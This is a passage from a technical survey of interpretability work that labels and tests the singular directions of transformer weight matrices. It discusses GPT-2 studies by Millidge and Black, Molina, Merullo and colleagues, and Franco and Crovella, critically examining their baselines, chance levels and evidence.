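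Naming a read direction vᵢ by its top tokens requires the extra assumption that hidden states at that layer represent a word in roughly the direction that the final layer uses to predict it. This is because W_U vᵢ scores each token by the dot product of vᵢ with the token's row of W_U, which is the coordinate along vᵢ of a hidden state equal to that row. Suppose the final layer represents fire along (1, 0) and music along (0, 1), while an early layer does the reverse. An early matrix with the read direction (1, 0) then responds to music, but its top token is "fire".

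The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, rests on the same assumption. It multiplies the hidden state at an intermediate layer by W_U to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. This is reasonable because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* describes a later variant, the tuned lens, which learns an affine map (a matrix and a bias) for each layer to improve the intermediate predictions. If every layer used the final layer's directions, these maps would have little to correct. The embedding matrix is safer than W_U for naming a read direction in the first layer, because the hidden states there are token embeddings (plus position vectors in some models).

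### Finding the top texts

The second method labels a read direction vᵢ from text, without a dictionary. One runs the model on a large sample of text, records cᵢ = vᵢᵀh for every token, and finds the passages with the largest values. A person or another language model then describes what these passages share. The label depends on the sample, since a direction for French legal terms will get some other label if the sample contains no French. The label also describes only the passages with the largest values, although most of the direction's contribution may come from tokens with ordinary values.

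Even a coherent set of passages can mislead. In the earlier example, the model has separate features for French and formality but no feature for informal French. The passages with the largest first singular coordinate would still be in informal French, so anyone would label the direction "informal French".

It is better to label a write direction uᵢ with texts where cᵢ, the coordinate of the matching read direction, is large in absolute value, because those are the texts on which the matrix writes along uᵢ. The dot product uᵢᵀh is large where the hidden state already lies along uᵢ, and the matrix need not write along uᵢ on those texts.

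### Millidge and Black's study of GPT-2

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits Beren Millidge and Sid Black with relating the singular vectors of OV matrices to the unembedding matrix. They did this in 2022 at the AI company Conjecture, mainly on GPT-2 medium (24 layers, 16 heads per layer, d = 1024). Earlier work had projected single neurons onto the vocabulary, but when Millidge and Black tried this, most neurons gave token lists that mixed several subjects. They therefore projected the singular vectors of the OV matrices and of each MLP's W_in and W_out instead.

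Many of the lists of top tokens were coherent. Head 10 of layer 22 had one direction for writing, two for recordings, and others for newspapers and social media. Head 8 of the same layer had directions for countries and cities, and one for computer operating systems. Head 3 had directions for cold, rain, hunting and dogs, but no overall subject. Most of head 2's lists had no recognisable theme.

The first singular vector was usually the hardest to connect with a subject, even though it had the largest singular value. Its top tokens were the most frequent words, and the tokens at its negative end were the least frequent.

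To measure how common the coherent lists were, Millidge and Black labelled 40 directions of W_in in each of the 24 layers by hand, at about three a minute. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme, a threshold they called subjective. They rejected lists with several themes and most doubtful cases. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth. Within a matrix, it was low for the first direction, higher for the middle ones and lower again towards the end.

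They then automated the work with GPT-3. One prompt asked for a theme or for the answer that there was none, and a second prompt asked whether the proposed theme was correct. A direction counted as interpretable only if it passed both. They applied this to the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. "70–80%" appears in the study with three different meanings:

| What the figure measures | How they obtained it |
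|---|---|
| Share of the top 50 directions with a clear theme, in later layers of GPT-2 medium | overall judgement |
| Share of a direction's tokens that must fit the theme | rule for labelling by hand |
| Share of the first 30 directions with a theme, in MLPs of three GPT-2 sizes | GPT-3 labels |

The automatic figures are probably too high. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the second prompt only partly corrected this. It reported a theme for every list if the prompt had too many positive examples, and for none if it had too many negative ones. It sometimes described every list as being about fire because one example was. Millidge and Black had no correct labels to test it against, and sometimes preferred its answers to their own. The automatic labels did not reproduce the rise and fall within a matrix that Millidge and Black had found by hand, which they acknowledged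 as a major inconsistency.

Early layers were harder to interpret, both by hand and with GPT-3. Millidge and Black, labelling by hand, found most directions uninterpretable in about the first five layers, and many of the rest concerned parts of speech, punctuation or fragments of words. GPT-3 found themes for 40–50% of the directions in early layers, compared with 80–90% in late ones. This could be because early matrices do less with topics or because the final layer's vocabulary is unsuited to describing them, and the lists don't show which.

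The method also worked much less well on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggested that these matrices handle syntax and position more than meaning. For example, a head that detects repeated tokens does so whatever the token is, so its singular vectors needn't favour any subject. We might also expect bad lists from such a head because its QK matrix has to be close to a multiple of a projection to match every token with itself equally well. Near-ties among its singular values would then make the individual vectors almost arbitrary.

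As a control, they applied the projection to matrices of random Gaussian numbers and saw no themes. This shows that not every direction gives a coherent list. It doesn't measure how often GPT-3 would have reported a theme in the random lists, which matters because GPT-3 tends to invent themes.

Millidge and Black also used the lists to search for a concept, by turning a set of words into a vector and looking for singular vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.15 to it. This is a weak match in 1,024 dimensions. GPT-2 medium has about 74,000 singular vectors with non-zero singular values in its OV and MLP matrices, and the best match between them and a random direction would be about 0.14. A search for words about fire did find the direction they had already identified with fire, so the method can work, but a result just above the threshold is weak evidence by itself.

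Finally, they tested the labels by editing the model. They deleted a direction by subtracting its term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the OV matrix. The other directions remained when they recomputed the SVD, as the algebra guarantees. They then deleted the fire direction in head 3 of layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other directions of the same head, and it rose when they deleted a direction about ice.

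This is better evidence than a list, though part of it follows from how Millidge and Black chose the label. A direction gets the label "fire" because W_U uᵢ has a large entry for that token. Deleting the direction therefore directly changes the token's logit by −σᵢcᵢ times that entry, and only one layer after layer 22 (counting from 0) can alter that change. The experiment adds that cᵢ was positive and fairly large on a prompt about fire. It doesn't show that cᵢ is small on other prompts. Millidge and Black also found that removing a direction from one matrix rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many matrices contribute to the same prediction.

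### Mixed results head by head

Averages hide how much heads differ. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, examined every head in three layers of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Whereas Millidge and Black had looked only at write directions in the OV matrices, Molina listed tokens for each read direction and its write direction together:

| Layer | Heads with a recognisable pattern | Examples |
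|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | |
| 5 | 1 of 12 | politics and chemistry |
| 11 | 9 of 12 | gender, places, occupations, names, punctuation |

In the occupations head, "Dairy" on the read side pairs with "USDA" on the write side, and "trading" pairs with "Sales". One of the nine heads appears to copy its input, so the tokens on its two sides are similar.

The layer 0 result helps separate the two explanations for unreadable early layers. Molina interpreted the read directions using the token embeddings, normalised as in that layer, so the dictionary for the read side was close to correct, but there was still no pattern. A poor dictionary therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in this layer.

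We can sometimes describe what a head does even when its singular vectors are unreadable. Molina also multiplied the embeddings of common nouns directly by the QK matrices of layer 0. With "time" as the query, three heads gave the highest scores to "time" itself. Another gave the highest scores to "Show", "bed" and "Movie", perhaps because the first two come before "time" in "Showtime" and "bedtime". The heads' behaviour was easier to see from these whole words than from the singular vectors of the layer's QK matrices, which gave a few clear pairs, such as programming symbols with "Python", but no consistent subject for any head.

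In the last layer, the query-side vectors of the QK matrices had much the same subjects as the OV matrices of the same heads, while the key-side vectors had none that Molina could identify. This result qualifies Millidge and Black's conclusion about QK matrices, though it comes from one layer of one small model.

### The unembedding matrix of three recent models

The entries of the unembedding matrix's left singular vectors are scores for tokens, so naming these directions requires no separate dictionary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* takes the 20 highest-scoring tokens on each of the first 30 directions in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In GPT-OSS, punctuation and short common words score highly on the first direction, as in Millidge and Black's study. Software terms, words from technical specifications or numbers score highly on others. The top tokens include adverbs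 such as "Ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably" on one Gemma direction, and Korean characters on several Qwen directions.

The paper also scores each list by the average cosine similarity between its tokens' rows in W_U. The mean score over the 30 directions is 0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma. Gemma's highest score, 0.88, is for a list of old spellings of English words with the long s, a letter that printers stopped using around 1800. The paper takes this as a sign that Gemma's training data contained many historical documents.

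The average similarity of 0.88 could mean that these spellings were common in Gemma's training data, but it is at least as plausible that they were almost absent from it. The paper says elsewhere that tokens that hardly occur in training can end up with rows that all point in nearly the same direction, which would also give them a high average similarity.

The program that produced these lists also includes only the tokens with the largest positive entries of uᵢ. The sign of uᵢ is arbitrary, so the tokens with the most negative entries are equally valid labels. This omission affects the paper's safety conclusions. The paper reports several Qwen directions with vocabulary too offensive to print and none in Gemma, but the program would have missed an offensive list at the negative end of a Gemma direction.

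The arbitrary sign of singular vectors could also explain an apparent effect of fine-tuning. In one version of Qwen, the top tokens of a direction are brackets, and in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions they are words from several languages. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reassigned the direction. But if the software returned the opposite sign for the second model, the top tokens would change completely even if the direction hadn't moved. The absolute cosine between the two vectors would show whether it had.

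### Automatic descriptions of attention directions

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* makes the most extensive attempt to label attention directions from texts. It first measures how much information a word carries. The researchers put 800 words into 150 questions with fixed answers, for example about a person's gender, and recorded the probability a model gave each answer. A word carries more information if it moves these probabilities further from their average over all 800 words. In ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, famous names and rare words generally scored high. The hidden states of low-scoring words, such as pronouns, changed more from one sentence to another.

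The researchers studied singular vectors mainly in Llama 3.2-1B, and also checked a fifth of the heads in Llama 3-8B. They compared each word's information score with the weighted sum of absolute coordinates described earlier, computed separately for a head's query, key and value directions (the two sides of the QK matrix and the read side of the OV matrix). The two were positively correlated, especially for keys and values, which fits the idea that informative words pass on more to other tokens. But a hidden state with a larger norm tends to have larger coordinates in every direction, so to know whether the result is specific to singular vectors, we would also need to measure the correlation for random directions.

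To describe what individual directions respond to, the researchers used a method that others had developed for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers used singular directions in place of latents. Four kinds of direction (including the write side of the OV matrix), with three vectors of each kind and two signs per vector, gave 12,288 candidates across 512 heads. The researchers ran 5 million tokens of text through the model, gave a language model the 16 passages with the highest values for each candidate, and asked it for a description.

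They scored each description on 28 further passages, 8 that activated the direction and 20 that did not. A language model had to pick out the activating ones from the description alone. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of its picks that are correct) and recall R (the share of activating passages that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The paper gives a chance level of 0.143, but this looks too low. If the scorer flips a coin for each passage, precision is about 8/28 and recall about 1/2, so F1 is about 0.36. Picking every passage gives an F1 of 0.44. Most of the examples the researchers print score between 0.85 and 1.00, well above both figures, but a direction that scores 0.3 would exceed their chance level while scoring lower than coin flips would.

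Many directions scored zero, meaning the scorer found none of the activating passages. The researchers suggest that these directions may respond to abstract properties that such descriptions miss. The directions may also have no single meaning. The scores cannot show which explanation is correct. The researchers also say it would be invalid to infer from high scores that the singular vectors are meaningful.

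Their most detailed example is head 25 of layer 11. The descriptions of its second query and key directions concern festivals and seasonal events, and one end of its second value direction concerns pumpkin spice and Halloween. In a sentence with both words, "pumpkin" attends strongly to "Halloween". When the researchers set the second singular value of the QK matrix to zero, that attention weakened, as one would expect from the labels. They showed the effect on attention scores, so how much the change affects the model's prediction remains open. The same head's first query and key directions concern places and abbreviations, so a name based on Halloween would not describe the whole head.

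They also tested whether the top direction could represent a whole head. For each pair of heads, they compared the terms σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ of their QK matrices, and found that pairs with similar terms had only slightly more similar attention patterns than other pairs.

### From a coherent list to a claim about the matrix

Suppose a direction's top tokens are "lawsuit", "judge" and "court", and we want to conclude that the matrix handles legal language along this direction. The argument needs these premises:

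1. Lists from comparable random directions have a theme less often.
2. The theme describes the direction as a whole, and not only the few tokens or passages at its extreme.
3. The dictionary suits the layer (for token lists only).
4. On real texts, the coordinate is large when the theme is present and small when it is absent.
5. The theme belongs to this direction in particular, and not to the whole subspace around it.

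If all of them hold, the matrix reads or writes legal language along the direction. Determining whether the rest of the model uses the result requires an intervention.

**Mixed lists.** The second premise fails most visibly when a list has several themes. Millidge and Black found enough of these lists to reject the idea that every singular direction has one meaning. The list for direction 26 of GPT-OSS's unembedding matrix combines "auditor" with "Avatar" and the word fragments "imperson", "vamp" and "sabot". *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* suggests that these tokens share an idea of authority, legitimacy and their subversion. That may be right, but a label this broad could fit many lists, and two unrelated features lying partly along the same direction could produce a similar list.

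A coherent list of tokens or concepts can still describe little of a singular direction. Millidge and Black turned the top tokens of a singular vector back into a hidden-state vector, but its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5, so it accounted for about a quarter of the original's squared length. Gentile and colleagues found the same problem in the image model CLIP. The concepts closest to a singular vector formed very coherent lists but reconstructed the vector poorly. Longer lists hardly helped, because the closest concepts are also close to each other. For example, a direction for red apples might get a list of apples or a list of red things.

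Their alternative writes each vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts, with a bonus for choosing concepts that resemble each other. This reconstructs the vectors better, but the coherence of the chosen concepts comes partly from the bonus. A test on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds gives more convincing evidence for the labels. Removing the directions whose labels concerned backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 45.1%. The labels were less useful for removing unsafe content. With unsafe captions as queries, the share of searches that found the matching safe image rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

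**The two ends of a direction.** The fourth premise is about coordinates, which have a sign. If cᵢ is negative, a write direction raises the tokens at the bottom of its list and lowers those at the top, so labeling the direction requires both lists and some idea of which sign occurs on real texts. Millidge and Black found directions with tokens related to fire at one end and ice at the other, and suggested that the model stores two concepts there because they rarely occur together. A single concept, temperature, would produce the same lists. The choice of sign can also make results look tidier than they are. For example, Molina kept whichever sign brought the write direction closest to some token's embedding.

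**Descriptions from random models.** We can test the first premise for text-based labels by applying the same procedure to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on hidden states from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from copies with randomised weights, and from the same models before training. A language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and tried to use the descriptions to recognise the tokens that activated them.

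Larger trained and random transformers scored about the same, but the smallest random models scored noticeably lower than trained ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers at each occurrence, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the descriptions pick up something real, but much of it is already in the text and survives multiplication by random matrices.

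They also found that most latents in random models responded to one token or a few, while latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. The scores do not reflect this difference. Responding to a single token also explains how a random direction could get a high score. Some frequent token will have a larger coordinate along the direction than the others, so the top passages will all contain that token, and a description such as "the word 'he'" will pick them out almost perfectly. One of the singular directions in Llama 3.2-1B has nearly this description and an F1 of 1.00.

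Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder latents, which are fitted to the hidden states, rather than singular vectors. Their result therefore shows only that a high score is weak evidence unless it is compared with the score for a random model, not that descriptions of singular vectors are meaningless. The evidence for token lists is somewhat stronger, because Millidge and Black's random matrices produced lists without themes.

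**Random directions in the same subspace.** Even the comparison with a Gaussian matrix is too weak a test of the fifth premise. The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix can point anywhere in the 1,024-dimensional space of hidden states, whereas an OV matrix in GPT-2 medium writes only to a 64-dimensional subspace. If training has associated that subspace with legal vocabulary, almost any direction within it may give a list of legal terms. This is a serious possibility because Millidge and Black found that a head's directions often cover different aspects of one broad subject.

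A stricter control would draw random directions from the same subspace. Take the first k singular vectors v₁ to vₖ, choose a random vector (a₁, …, aₖ) of length 1, and form

x = a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ

The labeller then labels x exactly as they label the singular vectors, with both signs, and without knowing which lists come from which source. For a full-rank matrix such as W_in, k must be small, say 30, because all the singular vectors span the whole space.

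Mixing two singular vectors can show whether a label describes one of them or the subspace they span. Suppose v₁ gives "fire" a score of 6 and "guitar" a score of 0, and v₂ reverses these scores. An equal mixture of v₁ and v₂ gives both tokens 6/√2 ≈ 4.2, so its list has two unrelated themes, and the singular vectors are clearly easier to name. Now suppose v₁ gives "lawsuit", "prison" and "court" scores of 6, 1 and 5, and v₂ gives them 1, 6 and 5. The equal mixture gives about 7.1 to "court" and 4.9 to each of the other two. Its list is as coherent as either of the originals, so the label "law" describes the subspace, and only a narrower label such as "lawsuits" could be specific to v₁.

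The same test works for descriptions from texts, except that it compares the singular vectors' F1 scores with those of random mixtures instead of with the 0.143 chance level. If the singular vectors don't score higher, researchers should name the head or the subspace rather than the individual directions.

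## Attention scores as sums of paired coordinates

As described earlier, the SVD of an attention head's QK matrix W splits each attention score into terms that pair a coordinate of the query token with one of the key token. If h and g are the normalised hidden states of these two tokens, the score before scaling and softmax is

hᵀWg = σ₁(u₁ᵀh)(v₁ᵀg) + σ₂(u₂ᵀh)(v₂ᵀg) + …

In GPT-2 small, this sum has at most 64 non-zero terms. In any other pair of orthonormal bases a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, the score is a double sum of (aᵢᵀh)(aᵢᵀWbⱼ)(bⱼᵀg) over i and j, so any coordinate of the query can be paired with any coordinate of the key. In the singular bases, uᵢᵀWvⱼ is σᵢ when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only coordinates with the same index are paired.

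A term is large only if both hidden states have a sizeable coordinate with that index. Take a head with three singular values:

| i | σᵢ | Query coordinate uᵢᵀh | Key coordinate vᵢᵀg | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The score is 21. The term for the largest singular value is zero because the key has no component along v₁, even though the query's largest coordinate is in that term. If the key's first coordinate were 0.5, the first term would be 25 and would exceed the sum of the other two.

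The terms in an attention score are numbers and can cancel, unlike the contributions to Wh, which are orthogonal vectors. In the example, the second term is larger than the whole score. Attention scores have no counterpart to the norm identity that would give each direction a definite share, so it is harder to say which directions a head "uses" for a pair of tokens.

### Composition between single components

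In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for directions that one head of GPT-2 small writes and a later head reads. They started from a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads pass a signal based on this to the last token, and mover heads, which copy a name to the output, then attend less to "John". Merullo and colleagues number layers, heads and singular components from 0, so 8.6 is head 6 in layer 8, and 8.6.2 is the third singular component of that head's OV matrix.

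Their measure is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced for whole matrices. Suppose an early head with OV matrix M writes to the query token of a later head with QK matrix W. In the column convention, the composition score is

‖MᵀW‖ / (‖M‖‖W‖)

with Frobenius norms. For a single component of M with write direction p, the component's own singular value cancels, which leaves

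‖Wᵀp‖ / ‖W‖ = √( Σᵢ σᵢ²(uᵢᵀp)² / Σᵢ σᵢ² )

The score measures how well p lines up with W's query-side singular directions, with more weight on those with larger singular values. For a random p in 768 dimensions, the score is about 0.036.

The same algebra shows why the score for whole matrices is often uninformative. The square of this score is an average of the components' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. If one of 64 equally strong components has a score of 0.5 and the others are at chance, the score for the whole matrix is only 0.07. Merullo and colleagues found that heads known to interact did not reliably have higher whole-matrix scores than random heads.

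Single components gave a much clearer result. The score of component 8.6.2 with the mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the components of head 8.6, whereas the largest of 64 normally distributed numbers is usually about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Each of the other inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) also had a dominant component. Two components of the duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in its connection to the inhibition heads. However, no component stood out in the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head, which continues repeated sequences.

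This is decent evidence that the singular basis matters. If head 8.6 wrote its signal along an arbitrary direction in its output subspace, that direction would usually mix many singular directions, and the high scores would be spread over many components.

### Changing the signal

To test whether the dominant components matter when the model runs, Merullo and colleagues removed them one at a time. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the other name. Removing the dominant component of one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

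They also kept just one component in each inhibition head and removed the rest:

| Component kept in each inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.7 |
| The one with the highest composition score | about 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

As in the three-term example, the largest singular value contributes almost nothing, though this time the matrices are OV matrices.

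The signal turned out to carry a name's position. Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's output with a multiple of the write direction of 8.10.1, on 100 prompts with the correct name first and 100 with it second. The sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first name or the second, regardless of which was correct. Because the replacement vector came from the weights, it contained no information about the names in the prompt. Random heads and components outside the identified channels did not have this effect.

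A subspace intervention can change behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use, so Merullo and colleagues also swapped the components' values between minimally different prompts. This removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits and made the model choose the other name in 35% of cases. Earlier work had reported 111.5% and 45.1% with a direction optimised for the task, and −8% and 0% with a baseline. The singular directions came fairly close to the optimised one without being fitted to the task.

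The same components affect recall from longer lists. In the Laundry List task, a prompt names N objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues made 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20. GPT-2 tends to choose the last object whether or not it is correct, and accuracy falls as the list grows. Scaling one component could steer the attention of head 9.9 to the first or last object but not to those in between.

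They therefore varied three components together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, on a grid from −100 to 100 along each axis. The space divided into regions, each of which made head 9.9 attend to a particular position in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up. Setting the components to values in the region for the correct position raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

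This intervention requires knowing the position of the correct answer, so it isn't a way to improve the model at the task. It shows that the mover head can attend to more positions than the model normally directs it to. The suggestion that crowding in this small space causes the failures on long lists is plausible, but larger models also fail on long lists, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether those models use the same mechanism.

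They also tried to find connections between heads from the weights alone. Component 8.3.0 had a high composition score with head 9.9, although nobody had linked the two heads before. On 84 pairs of contexts, head 8.3 attended more strongly from a verb to a noun that suited it, such as from "eating" to "pork". But adding a multiple of the component's write direction to the residual stream changed head 9.9's attention only slightly on average, and inconsistently across examples. A composition score can show that one head could affect another, but it doesn't measure the size of the coordinates on real text, which determines which terms of an attention score are large.

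### Keeping a few terms of the score

Franco and Crovella (2024) use those coordinates. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts, built from 15 templates and 106 names, and computed all 64 terms of the score for individual pairs of tokens. They considered cases where a head "fires", meaning it puts more than half of its attention on one token, and excluded attention to the first token. For one pair in head 8.6, the score was 28.1 and the attention weight about 0.83, and a handful of the 64 terms were much larger than the rest.

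To decide which terms to keep, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms then add up to at least the whole score. This is equivalent to keeping terms from the largest downwards until their sum reaches the score. In the three-term example, the second term, 24, already exceeds the score of 21, so it is the only one kept.

The method usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. Heads with different functions had different profiles:

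| Head | Function | Terms kept when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | attends to the previous token | mostly a single one |
| 8.6 | inhibition | about six, much the same across prompts |
| 9.9 | name mover | more, but with a recurring core |
| 3.0 | detects duplicate tokens | a broad set |

The same heads also had a small, consistent, but different set of terms when they were not firing. For head 9.9, Franco and Crovella took the 12 singular directions that appeared in at least 100 firings and measured how much of each token's hidden state lay in their span on the key side. This measure cleanly separated names from other words.

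Finally, they took the first 21 tokens of 256 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and again found small counts. They concluded that sparse scores are not limited to the IOI task.

### How many terms chance would leave

The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the selection rule also produces small counts from random numbers. For example, a score with the terms 5, 4, 3, −2 and −5 has a total of 5, so the rule keeps only the first term. It discards 4 and 3 as noise because −2 and −5 cancel them, and it discards −5 even though −5 is as large in absolute value as the term it keeps.

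Now let the 64 terms be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their total has a standard deviation of 8. If the total happens to be 8, each term averages 1/8, and the four largest add up to about 8.1. The rule therefore keeps about four or five. About 35 of the terms are positive, but some 30 of these are set against the negative ones. The same calculation for other totals gives:

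| Total | Standard deviations above zero | Terms kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 or 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| 16 | 2 | about 9 |
| 24 | 3 | about 15 |
| 32 | 4 | about 20 |

The counts from random terms thus cover the whole range that Franco and Crovella report. Real terms are products of two coordinates and a singular value, so even without learned structure they would probably be more uneven than normal draws, and the rule would then keep fewer. The result on the Pile doesn't resolve this problem, since a rule that yields small counts from random terms should yield them on any text. Franco and Crovella describe their rule as imperfect and perhaps too permissive, but the greater concern is that it would find sparsity even in terms with no learned structure.

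The recurrence of the same terms across prompts is better evidence, because independent random terms would not keep the same index. But the prompts come from 15 templates, and the tokens in each position play similar roles, so a head compares similar hidden states from prompt to prompt. Large terms would therefore recur in any fixed basis. The differences between heads are stronger evidence, since a head that matches every token with itself should need many directions, and head 3.0 does use many.

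The profile of head 4.11 fits its function less well than it seems to, because one term is not enough to pick out the previous token. Franco and Crovella suggest that detecting the previous token may require only one dimension. But with one term, any two queries whose coordinates have the same sign rank all the keys in the same order. Suppose tokens 7 and 8 are two such queries. Token 7 must score key 6 above key 7, and token 8 must do the reverse, which is impossible if they rank the keys in the same order. At least some of the information must therefore come from terms that the rule discards. The rule accounts for the size of one score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of other keys.

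### Tracing a score to earlier heads

The kept directions are still useful if they help find which earlier heads caused a head to fire. Each earlier head adds a vector o to the query token. Franco and Crovella measure the head's contribution as the sum of √σᵢ uᵢᵀo over the kept directions, with signs chosen so that the query's coordinates are positive. They do the same with vᵢ for the key token. They take the smallest set of heads that accounts for 70% of the total contribution, then repeat the process for each of those heads that fires.

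This formula is only an estimate. With the layer-normalisation divisor held fixed, adding o to the query token changes the score by exactly

Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢᵀo)(vᵢᵀg)

The estimate omits the key's coordinate vᵢᵀg, so writing along either of two equally weighted directions counts the same, even if the key's coordinate is 3 along one and 0.1 along the other.

Selecting terms made the traces much clearer. With all 64 terms, many heads appeared to contribute to the mover heads 9.9 and 10.0, and the links known from earlier work didn't stand out. With only the selected terms, head 8.6 stood out as a contributor to both mover heads, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 stood out as contributors to 9.9. This supports selecting terms, but Franco and Crovella did not select terms in another basis for comparison.

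The full trace started from the three main mover heads. The connections that appeared more than 170 times over the 256 prompts involved 21 heads. Of these, 11 were among the 16 heads of the known circuit that the trace could have reached, which gives a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. Picking 21 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random would give only two or three matches. However, the 11 matches include the three starting heads. Without those, the trace found 18 heads, which included 8 of the 13 remaining known heads.

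The other heads are not necessarily mistakes. For example, head 2.8, which attends to the verb of the sentence, was not part of the known circuit, but removing its signals affected performance on the task.

To test individual connections, Franco and Crovella removed the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the kept subspace, or added it a second time. For almost every connection they tested, removing it made the model worse at the task and boosting it made the model better. Local edits barely changed the hidden states, with cosine similarity before and after generally above 0.999. Head 9.6 was an exception, because removing its incoming signals at that head alone lowered its attention to the correct name but raised the name's logit.

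As a control, they repeated the edits with an equal number of singular directions of the same head, drawn at random from those the rule had discarded. The selected directions had larger effects, as we should expect, because the rule selects the largest positive terms and the discarded directions contributed less to begin with. The control shows that the rule picks out terms that matter for the task, but it leaves open whether singular directions do better than equally large components along other directions.

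### Comparing a key with its competitors

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) turned the tracing problem into a counterfactual one. They look for a small set of earlier components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. The method needs one forward pass per prompt.

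They also replaced the raw score with a measure that takes the other keys into account. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on this work, define the relative attention to a key as its score minus the average score of all the other keys. Let ḡ be the average hidden state of those other keys. Without rotary encoding, linearity gives

relative attention = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢᵀh)(vᵢᵀ(g − ḡ))

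A direction along which all the keys have the same coordinate now contributes zero, as it should. The method then takes the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the total. This is the earlier selection rule with new terms, so the calculation for random numbers still applies.

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it is easy to divide among components, but softmax is not linear. If a token's attention weight is above 1/n, where n is the number of available keys, its relative attention is always positive. However, positive relative attention does not guarantee a weight above 1/n. With three keys whose scaled scores are 5, 8 and −10, the relative attention to the first key is 5 − (−1) = 6, but its attention weight is below 5%. A component that lowered the third score to −20 would raise this relative attention to 11 but barely change the weights.

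The poster reports small subspaces, circuits comparable to those from other methods, and causal effects on performance. It also describes signals that produce attention sinks. These signals come from the key tokens in GPT-2 and from the query tokens in Gemma-2 2B.

### ACC++

In 2026, Franco and colleagues changed both the candidates and the objective in ACC++, whose treatment of biases and rotary encoding allows one QK matrix per head. They split the query's hidden state into the outputs oₘ of all earlier components, which turns the score into a sum over components and singular directions:

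hᵀWg = Σₘ Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢᵀoₘ)(vᵢᵀg)

Each pair (m, i) is one candidate signal. The formula includes the key's coordinate, which the 2024 estimate left out. The method computes each candidate's contribution to the score of every key. A similar sum covers components that write to the key tokens.

Next, ACC++ uses integrated gradients to estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight after softmax, averaging that effect as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. It then removes candidates in order of this estimate until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the connections in the circuit. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, or about 0.16 with 16 tokens.

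The resulting graphs are much smaller than those of the 2025 method. Besides IOI, the tasks are predicting a gendered pronoun and completing a range of years with a later year (greater-than):

| Task and model | Components, 2025 | Components, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
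| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun, GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun, Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than, Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

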